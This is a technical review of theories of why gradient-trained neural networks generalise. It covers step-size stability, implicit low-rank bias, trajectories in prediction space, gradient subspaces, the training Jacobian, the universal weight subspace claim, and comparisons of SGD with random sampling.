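Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and that size limits which minima it can settle into. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the displacement shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With many weights, the largest curvature in any direction must be below 2/η.

On the curve uv = 2, the largest curvature is u² + v². At (1.55, 1.29) this is about 4.07, so gradient descent can't settle there with a step size larger than about 0.49. At a step size of 0.5, a small displacement from the curve would switch sides and grow by 3.5 percent at every step.

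Finite steps also change the quantity that gradient flow conserves. Working out one step exactly shows that it multiplies u² − v² by

1 − η²(uv − 2)²

With steps of 0.1 from (1, 0.5), the difference falls from 0.75 to about 0.70, and training ends near (1.54, 1.30) instead of (1.55, 1.29). With steps of 0.495, the first step reduces the difference to about 0.34. Solutions are stable at this step size when the difference is below about 0.57, so training can now settle. Larger steps lead to more balanced weights, which have lower curvature. If the weights keep bouncing across the curve, the error stays nonzero, so the difference keeps falling, and the curvature of the nearby solutions falls with it.

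Step size also limits which functions training can settle on, not only which copy of a function it finds, because even the flattest copy has some curvature. For a product p, the lowest possible curvature is 2p, when both weights equal the square root of p. Steps of size η can therefore settle only at products below 1/η. With steps of 0.2, this network could never settle at a target of 10, from any start. The objection that rescaling can change sharpness at will doesn't affect this limit, which already allows for the most favourable rescaling.

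In this small network, step size rules out functions that need large weights. In deep networks, it is less clear whether step size mainly rules out functions that generalise badly. Lau and colleagues found that larger steps led to lower learning coefficients and higher test accuracy in ResNet18, which is some evidence that it does, although the learning coefficient and the largest curvature are different measures.

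Deep networks often train close to this limit. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Jeremy Cohen and Alex Damian, 2024) explains that training typically oscillates, in a regime called the edge of stability, even when every step uses the whole training set. The loss sometimes rises from one step to the next but falls over longer periods. Because the exact path is hard to analyse, the paper derives an equation, the central flow, for the path averaged over the oscillations. In the paper's experiments, this equation accurately predicted the long-term paths of ordinary neural networks.

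The two-weight example shows why the average path differs from gradient flow. As the weights bounce around the curve, the error alternates between positive and negative and roughly averages to zero, but its square stays positive, so u² − v² shrinks steadily. Cohen and Damian also found that adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size as they go, implicitly move towards regions where they can take larger steps. These effects don't occur under gradient flow, so calculations that assume infinitely small steps can miss part of what selects the final network.

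### Matrix factorisation and low rank

Matrix completion is a harder test of this view, because most of the answer does not appear in the data. The task is to fill in a table of numbers from a few known entries, assuming that the full table has low rank. A table of rank one is one column multiplied by one row, and a table of rank k is a sum of k such products.

If gradient descent adjusts the entries of the table directly, the unknown ones have a gradient of zero and never move, so the training loss reaches zero but the predictions are useless. If it instead adjusts two full square matrices, U and V, whose product is the table, every table is still possible. But correcting one known entry now changes a row of U and a column of V, which changes other entries in the same row and column of the table. Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, credit Gunasekar and colleagues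 with discovering in 2017 that gradient descent on such a product tends to find low-rank tables without any penalty on rank.

A calculation with two known diagonal entries suggests why. The targets are 4 and 1, and each entry is a product of two weights that both start at 0.001. Gradient flow changes a product p with target s at the rate 2p(s − p), so while p is small it grows exponentially, and faster for the larger target. At time 4, the first product has practically reached 4 and the second is only 0.003. Gradient flow on the entries themselves would have brought both to about 98 percent of their targets. Factorisation from a small start therefore fits the strongest component of the table first. If a few components are enough to fit the known entries, the others may never grow.

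Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm if it starts infinitesimally close to zero and takes infinitesimal steps. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which measure the strengths of a matrix's separate components. According to Gerbelot and colleagues, the conjecture is proven in some cases and false in others. Arora and colleagues tested it in 2019 with products of several matrices. When many entries were known, the resulting tables had close to the smallest nuclear norm. When few were known, according to Kerekes and colleagues' summary, gradient descent tended to find tables with a lower effective rank even though their nuclear norm was higher, and this tendency grew stronger as the number of matrices increased.

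A two-by-two example by Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen shows that no norm can explain all such cases. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry, a, is unknown. The nuclear norm of the completed table is √(a² + 4), which is smallest at a = 0, so the norm-based prediction is a = 0. The determinant is a × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every a.

Suppose gradient flow starts from a product of two matrices with a positive determinant, at a point where the conserved quantities are all zero. The determinant then stays positive, for the same reason that uv stayed positive from (1, 1). Training can never fit the three entries exactly, but unlike the two-weight network, it can get arbitrarily close. If the bottom right entry is within ε of 0 and the other two are close to 1, a positive determinant requires a to be larger than about 1/ε in size. So if the loss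 goes to zero, a grows without limit, and so does every norm of the table. The second singular value becomes negligible compared with the first, so gradient flow approaches rank one while moving ever further from the solution with the smallest norm.

### How much of the preference belongs to the optimiser

In the two-weight network and in matrix completion, the outcome depended on how the weights combine into a function as well as on gradient descent. Linear classifiers show this most clearly, because networks with very different designs can compute exactly the same functions. The table gives the quantity that gradient descent minimizes in each case for separable data, as Gerbelot and colleagues and Kerekes and colleagues report, subject to the coefficients classifying every example with a margin of at least 1.

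| How the network forms its coefficients | Quantity minimised | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | Euclidean norm | Uses many inputs |
| Several fully connected linear layers | Euclidean norm | Uses many inputs |
| Two diagonal layers, where each coefficient is a product of its own two weights | Sum of absolute values | Ignores many inputs |
| One hidden convolutional layer, all linear | Sum of the absolute strengths of the frequencies | Uses few frequencies |

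In all four cases, training gives the same result as looking for the smallest Euclidean norm of the weights themselves. With two diagonal layers, each coefficient β is the product of two weights, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at 2|β|, when both have size √|β|. Minimising the sum of the squared weights therefore minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With the single positive example (1, 2), one unit converges to the direction (1, 2), whereas two diagonal layers converge to (0, 1), which ignores the first input.

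According to Gerbelot and colleagues, a preference for small weights, combined with the architecture, roughly explains what gradient descent selects in certain models trained infinitely long with the logistic loss. This explanation often fails for the squared loss, and for the logistic loss after a finite time. They rank the architecture as the largest influence on the final function, because it determines how changes in the weights change the function. The geometry of the search in weight space, such as gradient descent versus coordinate descent, comes second, and choices such as initialisation, batch size and step size come last. The ranking is a judgement based on worked examples, not a measurement.

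In the lectures, architecture matters because it changes the path that gradient descent takes. This would matter even if all functions had the same volume, whereas in the account of Valle Pérez and colleagues, architecture matters because it gives simple functions more volume.

Kerekes and colleagues found a way to remove this influence without changing the architecture. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given small change in the weights. Natural gradient descent measures the change in the model's predictions instead. With infinitely small steps, and under some technical conditions, its path through function space is the same however the weights are arranged. If ordinary gradient descent generalises on a task and natural gradient descent doesn't, the arrangement of the weights must have influenced the path that ordinary gradient descent took.

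They first proved that natural gradient flow loses the preference for large margins. When there are more weights than examples, it pushes the outputs for all training examples towards equal size, so every example affects the boundary, not just the closest. They then compared ordinary and natural gradient descent on a classification task with 1,000 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. With fewer examples than inputs, ordinary gradient descent on two or three diagonal layers reached up to 90 percent test accuracy, while natural gradient descent did no better than chance. In matrix completion with tables of rank five, ordinary gradient descent on a product of matrices found low-rank solutions from few known entries. Natural gradient descent fitted the known entries but learned nothing about the others, even after an extensive search over training settings.

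Following the loss downhill to a perfect fit is therefore not enough for good generalisation, even in a suitable architecture. The result is also awkward for an account based only on the architecture's prior over functions, since changing the optimiser leaves that prior as it was. Products of several random matrices do tend to have low effective rank before any training, so simplicity at the start could have contributed to the success of ordinary gradient descent. To check this, Kerekes and colleagues gave shallow models the starting tables of deeper ones and then trained them by ordinary gradient descent. The change made a negligible difference, which suggests that training dynamics produced nearly all of the preference for low rank. (Guess and check on matrix factorisation is a more direct test of whether volume would have been enough.)

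It is uncertain how far this carries over to practical networks. The experiments used linear models and gradients computed on all the data, and Kerekes and colleagues say natural gradient descent may well generalise in other settings. In the classification task, it became more accurate when they measured changes in prediction over a much larger set of inputs than the training set, but it still didn't match ordinary gradient descent's best results. Its failure therefore came partly from measuring those changes on too few inputs, not only from losing the influence of the architecture.

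## The fourth view: the data confine training to few directions

The third view explains why a given recipe ends at particular networks, but not why very different recipes and architectures often produce networks that behave alike. Pratik Chaudhari of the University of Pennsylvania, James Sethna of Cornell University, Mark Transtrum of Brigham Young University and their colleagues think the task causes this similarity. Real inputs vary strongly in a few ways and only slightly in all the others. On this view, any network trained on them has few important things to learn and learns them in much the same order.

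### Comparing networks by their predictions

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares networks by their predictions, because networks with different architectures have no weights in common. A network that sorts N images into C classes gives each image C probabilities that add up to 1, so N(C − 1) numbers describe all its predictions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so every network, at every moment of its training, is a point in the same 450,000-dimensional space.

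The distance between networks u and v is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the images:

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(p_u(c) p_v(c))

Here p_u(c) is the probability that network u gives to class c for image n. The distance is zero if the two networks make identical predictions. Mao and colleagues use "ignorance" for the point that gives every class the same probability and "truth" for the point that gives the right class a probability of 1. With ten classes, the distance between these two points is −log √0.1, or about 1.15.

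They then drew a map of the networks, using as few dimensions as possible to reproduce these distances. The method, intensive principal component analysis, calculates one eigenvalue λ_k for each dimension of the map and ranks the dimensions by its size. The first m dimensions capture this share of the pairwise structure:

1 − √(Σ_{k>m} λ_k² / Σ_k λ_k²)

Some eigenvalues are negative, and separation along those dimensions reduces the distance between two points instead of increasing it.

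### What 151,407 networks have in common

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. They used one fully connected network, four convolutional networks and a vision transformer (a transformer applied to images). They varied the optimiser, step size, batch size, weight decay and random seed, and also trained some networks on flipped and cropped copies of the images. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 points after they removed some failed runs. A smaller experiment on ImageNet used three architectures.

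| Images | Networks saved | Dimensions of prediction space | Captured by 3 dimensions | Captured by 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 151,407 | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test | 151,407 | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 50,000 training images | 792 | 49,950,000 | 84% | 96% |

These percentages depend on the measure, because squaring the eigenvalues gives most of the weight to the largest ones. When Mao and colleagues added up the errors in the individual distances instead, ten dimensions accounted for 56 percent of the distances on the CIFAR-10 test images.

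Some networks train faster than others, so the researchers compared whole trajectories at equal progress towards the truth. Architecture made the largest difference. Convolutional networks formed one cluster, and fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each cluster, networks at the same stage were about 0.1 apart on average, compared with 1.15 between ignorance and truth. The optimiser made the second-largest difference, mainly for convolutional networks. Step size, weight decay and random seed had little effect. A residual network with 43.9 million weights followed nearly the same route as one with 0.3 million, only faster. Networks that had first learned random labels started far from ignorance, but they soon joined the others when trained on the true labels.

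The result for training images is limited evidence about generalisation. Nearly all networks start close to ignorance, and all those that fit the labels confidently end close to the truth, even if they fail on new images, so only the route between these points can differ. The test images are more informative. On those, trajectories ended as far as 0.58 from the truth, compared with 0.02 on the training images, and median test error ranged from 9.6 percent for the large residual network to 39.7 percent for the fully connected one. Networks with the same architecture still tended to make the same mistakes.

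Networks take a longer route than the shortest path from ignorance to truth, on which they would become more certain about all images at the same rate. They probably fit easy images early and confusing ones late. Mao and colleagues suggest that this shared order makes the map low-dimensional. They drew a second map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and the averages of networks early and late in training. When they left out the networks furthest from the truth, this map reproduced the distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original map.

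### Sloppy data

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, explains why networks share an order of learning in the case of linear models. The group argues that the reason must lie in the task, because deep networks can fit almost any labels and so limited flexibility can't explain the shared order. They justify using linear models by showing that linear networks trained on CIFAR-10, although they don't fit the data perfectly, move through much the same part of prediction space as deep ones.

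The explanation rests on the correlation matrix of the inputs, K = XXᵀ/n, where each row of X is one of n training inputs. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the inputs vary in different directions. In photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation and fine detail for little. Mao and colleagues call data "sloppy" if the eigenvalues fall geometrically, each smaller than the last by the same factor:

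λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c)

They found roughly this pattern in photographs, text and recordings of birds.

If the weights are w and the targets y, the residuals are r = Xw − y. For half the mean squared error, the gradient is Xᵀr/n, so a step of size α changes w by −αXᵀr/n and r by −αXXᵀr/n, which is −αKr. After t steps, the residuals are therefore

r_t = (I − αK)^t r₀

and the part of the residual along the i-th eigenvector has shrunk by the factor (1 − αλᵢ)^t. Suppose each eigenvalue is a tenth of the previous one (c ≈ 2.3) and α = 0.5.

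| Direction | Eigenvalue | Residual left after 100 steps | Residual left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 61% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 99.5% | 61% |

After 100 steps, training has fitted two directions and begun on a third, however many examples there are. Adding two more directions takes 100 times as many steps. If a linear rule with random weights produced the targets, the targets also vary little in the weak directions, and the typical squared error falls by more than 99 percent in the first 100 steps.

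Three quantities set the dimension of the trajectories: the number of steps, the rate c, and the scale of the true weights relative to the initial ones. If the initial weights are comparatively small, every run starts with nearly the same residuals, −y, and follows nearly the same curve. Large initial weights spread the runs out and add dimensions.

The shared starting point may matter more than the data. In 2023, Mao and colleagues trained networks on artificial inputs, some sloppy and some varying equally in all directions. For both kinds, ten dimensions captured 87 percent of the structure when the networks started near ignorance, and 85 percent when they started from ten different points. The linear model may explain why the dimension was low even without sloppy inputs. If all eigenvalues are equal, every residual shrinks at the same rate, so each run moves in a straight line towards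 the targets. Runs from one starting point then follow the same line, and runs from ten starting points span at most ten dimensions. Sloppy inputs did make runs from different starting points converge quickly, and Mao and colleagues name both the structure of the data and the shared start as likely causes of the low dimension.

The optimiser and the architecture still matter in the linear analysis. The factor (1 − αλᵢ)^t comes from gradient descent. Natural gradient descent, which Kerekes and colleagues found to generalise badly on their tasks, would shrink all the residuals at the same rate. In a deep network, the matrix that replaces K also depends on the architecture.

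Memorisation is a further problem for the analogy. Random labels vary as much in the weak directions as in the strong ones. If the 50 targets in the numerical example were random, 100 steps would remove only about 5 percent of the squared error, and fitting all 50 would take more steps than anyone could run. In the experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, real networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than to fit the true ones. The linear model therefore describes how networks learn real labels better than it explains what they could learn.

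### Intrinsic dimension

Similar predictions don't imply similar weights. Mao and colleagues found that a few directions did not account for the weights of networks with the same configuration but different random seeds. The share of the variation that the top directions explained fell in proportion to the number of seeds. Claims that training is low-dimensional in weight space therefore need separate evidence.

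An early approach was to restrict training to a random slice of weight space. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, drew random initial weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with d columns, and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They trained only the d numbers in z, so the weights could move in d directions instead of D. They repeated this with larger values of d until good solutions appeared, and called the first value of d that worked the intrinsic dimension. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was in the hundreds or low thousands. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the method to fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a particular task, and found that a few hundred dimensions could be enough for a language model.

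A low intrinsic dimension means that solutions are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but almost always crosses a plane. More generally, if the solutions form a flat set of dimension s in a D-dimensional space, a random slice typically needs at least D − s dimensions to meet it. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) defines intrinsic dimension as this difference, the co-dimension of the solution set. For the earlier linear model with a million weights and 50,000 linearly independent inputs, the intrinsic dimension is 50,000.

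Ordinary training can use all D directions, and each random slice leads to a different network, so the measurement doesn't show that ordinary training stays in a small region. If anything, the result supports the first two views, on which good solutions fill much of weight space. The networks found this way also have short descriptions. One trained in a 1,000-dimensional slice needs only 1,000 numbers and the seed that generated the slice, or about 32,000 bits. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the description-length bound limits the gap between training and true error to about 0.47, whereas the bound for Small Inception at full precision was vacuous.

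### The tiny-subspace dispute

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, made a stronger claim about unrestricted training. They found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in the space spanned by the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. There are about as many of these directions as classes in the data, so about ten for CIFAR-10, and they change little over long periods of training. They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this space.

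Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025). They trained networks with SGD until the gradient lay almost entirely in the steep directions, then kept only part of each update. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the steep part, but fell about as fast as before when they kept only the small remainder. The stall did not occur because training was nearly finished, since a convolutional network had reached only 53 percent training accuracy when they made this change.

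Their explanation uses a loss with two weights, ½(1000x² + y²), which is a narrow valley along the y-axis. One batch of data adds 100xy to this loss, and another subtracts it. Near the point x = 0, y = 1, with a learning rate of 0.0001, each SGD step pushes x to one side or the other by about 0.01. The valley is so steep that these small displacements typically make the x part of the full gradient about 20 times as large as the y part. But the movements in x mostly cancel out, while y shrinks steadily, halving in about 7,000 steps. If one keeps only the x part of each step, y never changes and the loss can't fall further.

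The noise from small batches is therefore the main reason the gradient aligns with the steep directions. When Song and colleagues switched to gradients computed on all the data, with small steps, the alignment quickly disappeared. With large steps, the alignment occurred at the edge of stability even without batch noise, but the part of the updates along the steep directions again did not lower the loss.

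Later experiments support this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part of the updates from the start of training and often matched or exceeded SGD's test accuracy, though many runs with larger steps diverged. In *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the steep part hardly changed training speed, but rescaling the rest changed it a lot. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same division when several computers trained copies of a network separately and periodically averaged them.

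Some methods for saving memory in training also rely on a small gradient subspace, which they recompute from time to time. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) found that only about 39 of 128 directions in this subspace were reproducible, and the rest were noise. The subspace seemed to rotate almost completely at each update, but two estimates made at the same step disagreed just as much. The same held across four families of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

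These experiments show that the size of the gradient in a direction is a poor guide to whether the network learns anything there. They don't establish how many directions learning needs, because removing ten directions from a space of millions leaves nearly all of it.

### The training Jacobian

A different way to find the directions that matter is to change the initial weights slightly and see how the final weights change. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, did this for every direction at once by differentiating through the whole of training. The result is a matrix J, and for small changes

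change in final weights ≈ J × change in initial weights

Its singular values give the factors by which training stretches or shrinks changes to the starting point in different directions. In the linear regression example with input (1, 2), gradient descent erases any change along (1, 2), so one singular value is 0. It preserves any change at right angles to (1, 2), so the other is 1.

Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and 4,810 weights on small images of digits. About 3,000 of the singular values were extremely close to 1, and changes to the starting weights in those directions kept the same direction after training. Training left such changes almost untouched, even when they were very large. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the bulk. (Song and colleagues use the same word for all directions outside the steep ones, and their networks did learn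 in the bulk as they define it.) In the remaining directions, training either magnified the changes, sometimes by orders of magnitude, or partly cancelled them.

Moving the final weights along the bulk had practically no effect on predictions for the test images. But it clearly affected predictions for digits with inverted colours, and on images of white noise it had about as much effect as moving the weights in other directions. For example, if a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it get no gradient and keep their random starting values, but they affect the predictions for any image in which the pixel is not blank. Two networks can therefore compute the same function on the test images but different functions on inputs far from the training data.

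Several comparisons link the bulk to the data. Networks with different random seeds had much more similar bulks than chance would produce, as did networks trained on true and shuffled labels. Training on white noise left almost no bulk. The inputs therefore affect the bulk far more than the labels do, which fits the fourth view well. This also fits the random-label experiment, since training leaves much the same directions alone whether a network generalises or memorises. But that means the bulk can't explain why only one of them generalises.

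When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to bulk directions, it failed unless they included about 4,000 directions, which is more than the bulk contains. Training outside the bulk worked essentially as well as ordinary training. That leaves about 1,800 of the 4,810 directions active, a sizable minority. Training also worked when restricted to about 300 of the directions in which it shrinks changes.

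The method takes too much computation to use on large networks. For a convolutional network with 61,706 weights, computing the singular values alone took hundreds of processor-days. Most of the values were very close to 1 here too, but it is unknown whether this holds for language models. J also describes only the region around one starting point.

### The universal subspace claim

The boldest claim about weights is that networks trained on different tasks all use the same few directions. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025, revised October 2026), Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 networks. For each layer, they combined the weight matrices of all networks with the same architecture and extracted the directions that account for most of the variation. They report that networks converge to shared subspaces "regardless of initialization, task, or domain".

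Their largest collections contain 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B and about 500 vision transformers. The adapters were made with LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In most layers of both collections, a few directions captured most of the variation (16 or fewer for the adapters).

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether networks still work after projection onto the shared directions. Accuracy fell from 94.4 to 94.1 percent for vision transformers from the collection, and from 91.3 to 87.8 percent for five others that weren't used to find the directions. Adapters rebuilt from the discarded directions did far worse than those rebuilt from the leading ones. To learn a new task, they kept the shared directions fixed and trained about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. This gave 96.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10,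 compared with 99.0 percent for full training. The gap was larger on a set of flower photographs, with 90.1 percent compared with 98.8 percent.

These results are useful for compressing and reusing networks, but they are weaker evidence about where training leads, because many of the networks began from the same pretrained weights. All 500 adapters modify one Mistral model, and the 50 LLaMA3-8B networks are also fine-tuned versions. The origin of the vision transformers is less clear. Kaushik and colleagues took them from a public website without selecting among them and describe their initialisations as varied. In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (2025), posted by lukeplato, one commenter says that the vision transformers are 500 fine-tuned versions of a single base model. The commenter mentions looking at only one of the referenced models,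 so the claim is unconfirmed.

*Model Merging* (2026) notes that independently trained networks can be far apart merely because their hidden units are in a different order. Fine-tuning keeps the order established in pretraining, so networks fine-tuned from the same model share it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that averaging the weights of such networks often works, whereas averaging independently trained networks usually produces one that performs badly.

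*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. In three families of language models, the weights of each block before and after further training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Shuffling the attention heads of one version, which leaves its function unchanged, lowered the similarity of the attention weights to between 0.07 and 0.15. If fine-tuned networks have a similarity of 0.99 to their base model, the base weights account for about 98 percent of their squared length. An analysis that doesn't subtract the base weights first will find a dominant shared direction whatever the networks have learned.

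The networks trained from scratch are therefore the better test. Nine ResNet-50 networks, each trained independently on a different data set, averaged 77.9 percent accuracy after projection, compared with 81.0 percent before. Twenty small networks that each represent one three-dimensional shape also still represented their shapes after projection. These results are evidence for some shared structure, but both collections are small, and both scored as poorly suited to the analysis on Kaushik and colleagues' own measure. ResNet-50 is also a convolutional network, and convolution favours certain local patterns, such as edge detectors, whatever the data. The architecture may therefore produce the shared structure that the fourth view attributes to the task. Networks trained from scratch may also share a random seed, which could keep their hidden units aligned much as shared pretraining does.

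The theory in the paper does not fill the gap. Its main theorem is that if tasks come from some distribution and each network approximately learns its task, the leading directions estimated from T networks approach the true leading directions of that distribution. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√T if each network learns its task well enough. Such directions exist even if they capture very little of the variation, and the theorem does not establish how much they capture. The theorem also concerns the functions that the networks compute. The paper extends it to weights only for simplified linear versions of networks that all start from the same weights, so the extension assumes the shared starting point that critics think explains the result.

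*Position* (2026), which argues for AI systems that generate the weights of other networks, stretches the hypothesis by citing it as suggesting that different architectures share subspaces. Kaushik and colleagues compare networks only within an architecture. Mao and colleagues found that weights from different seeds share no small set of directions, which is evidence against the hypothesis. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Mao and colleagues compared whole sets of weights and Kaushik and colleagues analysed each layer separately. A much clearer test would be to train a large collection of transformers from scratch with different seeds and analyse them with and without first aligning their hidden units. Kaushik and colleagues leave controlled experiments that isolate such factors to future work.

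## Are the networks found typical? Tests by random sampling

Comparing trained networks with ones found by guess and check would show most directly how much gradient descent contributes beyond the architecture, but the test takes a lot of computation. A function that answers at random fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 2^-n, so fitting 32 labels would take about 4.3 billion draws on average. Random networks may need fewer draws because they produce some functions more often than others, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers have therefore used either very small training sets or indirect ways of sampling.

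### Competing versions of the volume hypothesis

Researchers use "volume hypothesis" for claims of different strength. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko use it to mean that, among weight settings with no training errors, those with low test error fill a large volume. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) go further and claim that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser, so sampled networks should do about as well as trained ones. Scherlis and Belrose, whose estimates of local volume appeared earlier, claim that gradient descent tends to end in regions of low training loss that have a large volume. That could be true even if the largest regions generalised badly.

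Suppose accuracy on a yes-or-no task is 50 percent for guessing, 83 percent for a typical network that fits the training data, and 96 percent for a trained network. Volume then accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, yet trained networks are far from typical. This could support the version held by Pakman and his co-authors, but not the one held by Chiang and colleagues. These figures are close to a real result described below.

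### Comparing SGD with a Bayesian learner

The most detailed claim comes from the odd-or-even digit experiment, in which Mingard and colleagues tested whether SGD finds each function about as often as random sampling does. For a function f that fits the training set S, the Bayesian probability is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S. The corresponding probability for SGD, P_SGD(f|S), is the share of successful training runs that end at f. They estimated it by training a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and counting how often each labelling of the 100 test images appeared.

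Guess and check was impossible with 10,000 training images, so Mingard and colleagues approximated P_B with a Gaussian process. If the layers of a random network are infinitely wide, its outputs on any list of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which one can calculate from the architecture. Standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs once the training outputs are known. They set the training outputs to 1 or −1 according to the labels, sampled the test outputs from this distribution a million times, and took the sign of each output as the predicted label.

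SGD and Gaussian-process sampling agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian-process draws. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of only about 10^-30. Mean test error was slightly lower for the Gaussian process, at 1.61 percent, than for SGD, at 1.88 percent.

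Most runs stopped as soon as the network made no training errors, which could have hidden a bias that builds up later. But agreement was about as good when Mingard and colleagues used Adagrad, another optimiser, and trained for 64 further passes over the data. Agreement was also good for a convolutional network on photographs of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. On the digits, it became closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

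They compare this to the evolution of RNA, where random mutation and selection reach folded shapes roughly in proportion to how many genetic sequences produce each one. A search can find common outcomes first without sampling all outcomes evenly.

Similar error rates on the same few images would be enough to make the two methods agree on most of the hundreds of functions, so their agreement is less surprising than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, which makes a function's frequency roughly a product of error rates for single images. Ten ambiguous images are enough to produce 1,024 functions.

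The approximation also uses a stricter definition of fitting the data. Guess and check accepts any network whose training outputs all have the right sign, even if some are barely on the right side of zero, whereas the Gaussian process described above requires outputs close to 1 or −1. Mingard and colleagues also used a version that requires only the right sign, but it needed a further approximation and matched the optimisers less closely. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also object that the method assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks.

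The match became much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 percent of the training labels. The mean error was 13.4 percent for SGD and 5.80 percent for the Gaussian process. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3 percent of the Gaussian-process draws, but only 24.3 percent of the SGD runs. They attribute this to smaller differences in volume between the functions that fit noisy labels, which let other influences on SGD matter more.

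Batch size also affected the error on clean data. With Adam, the mean error rose from 1.13 percent with batches of 32 images to 2.67 percent with batches of 512. Mingard and colleagues treat this as a matter of tuning a network that already generalises. But the error more than doubled, and a prior over functions cannot explain that increase, because the prior was the same in both cases.

### Guess and check on small training sets

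Chiang and colleagues trained networks by guess and check and by other methods that need no gradients. Their conference slides illustrate bad solutions with small poisoned networks that fit 11 training points but fail on five test points. The team concluded that gradient-free methods avoid such solutions just as SGD does, so the loss landscape must be the reason.

Peleg and Hein repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison and found that its starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to find 2,000 sets of weights with which LeNet, a small convolutional network, fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original comparison, the average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With the standard Kaiming initialisation, which scales the starting weights to the size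 of the layer, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guess and check did not improve.

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images. Large weights don't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its answers.

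Chiang and colleagues had compared networks with similar training losses. Since larger weights can lower the loss without changing any answers, they first divided each network's outputs by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. A layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This norm can grow with a layer's width even when the layer magnifies nothing, which makes networks of different widths hard to compare. For example, a layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a norm of 10, and one that passes on 400 numbers unchanged has a norm of 20.

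Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by the network's greatest sensitivity to small changes in the input, measured on the training and test images. At a fixed loss, wider guessed networks had seemed to generalise better under the old measure, but generalised worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main results on plain average test accuracy, which doesn't depend on either choice of divisor.

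They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the training data. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks were much like those from ordinary SGD. SGD had no training errors to correct, so its benefit came from moving among solutions that already fit. One possible reason is the movement towards larger margins that Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. Margins are probably not the whole reason, because SGD networks stopped after one pass over the data had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks but were still more accurate at the same loss.

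In a larger comparison, Peleg and Hein used up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10 and tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network. Greater width made networks trained by SGD generalise better, but it hardly affected how well guessed networks generalised or the probability of guessing one that fits the training images. Extra layers made guessed networks generalise worse and either worsened SGD's results or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but they do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

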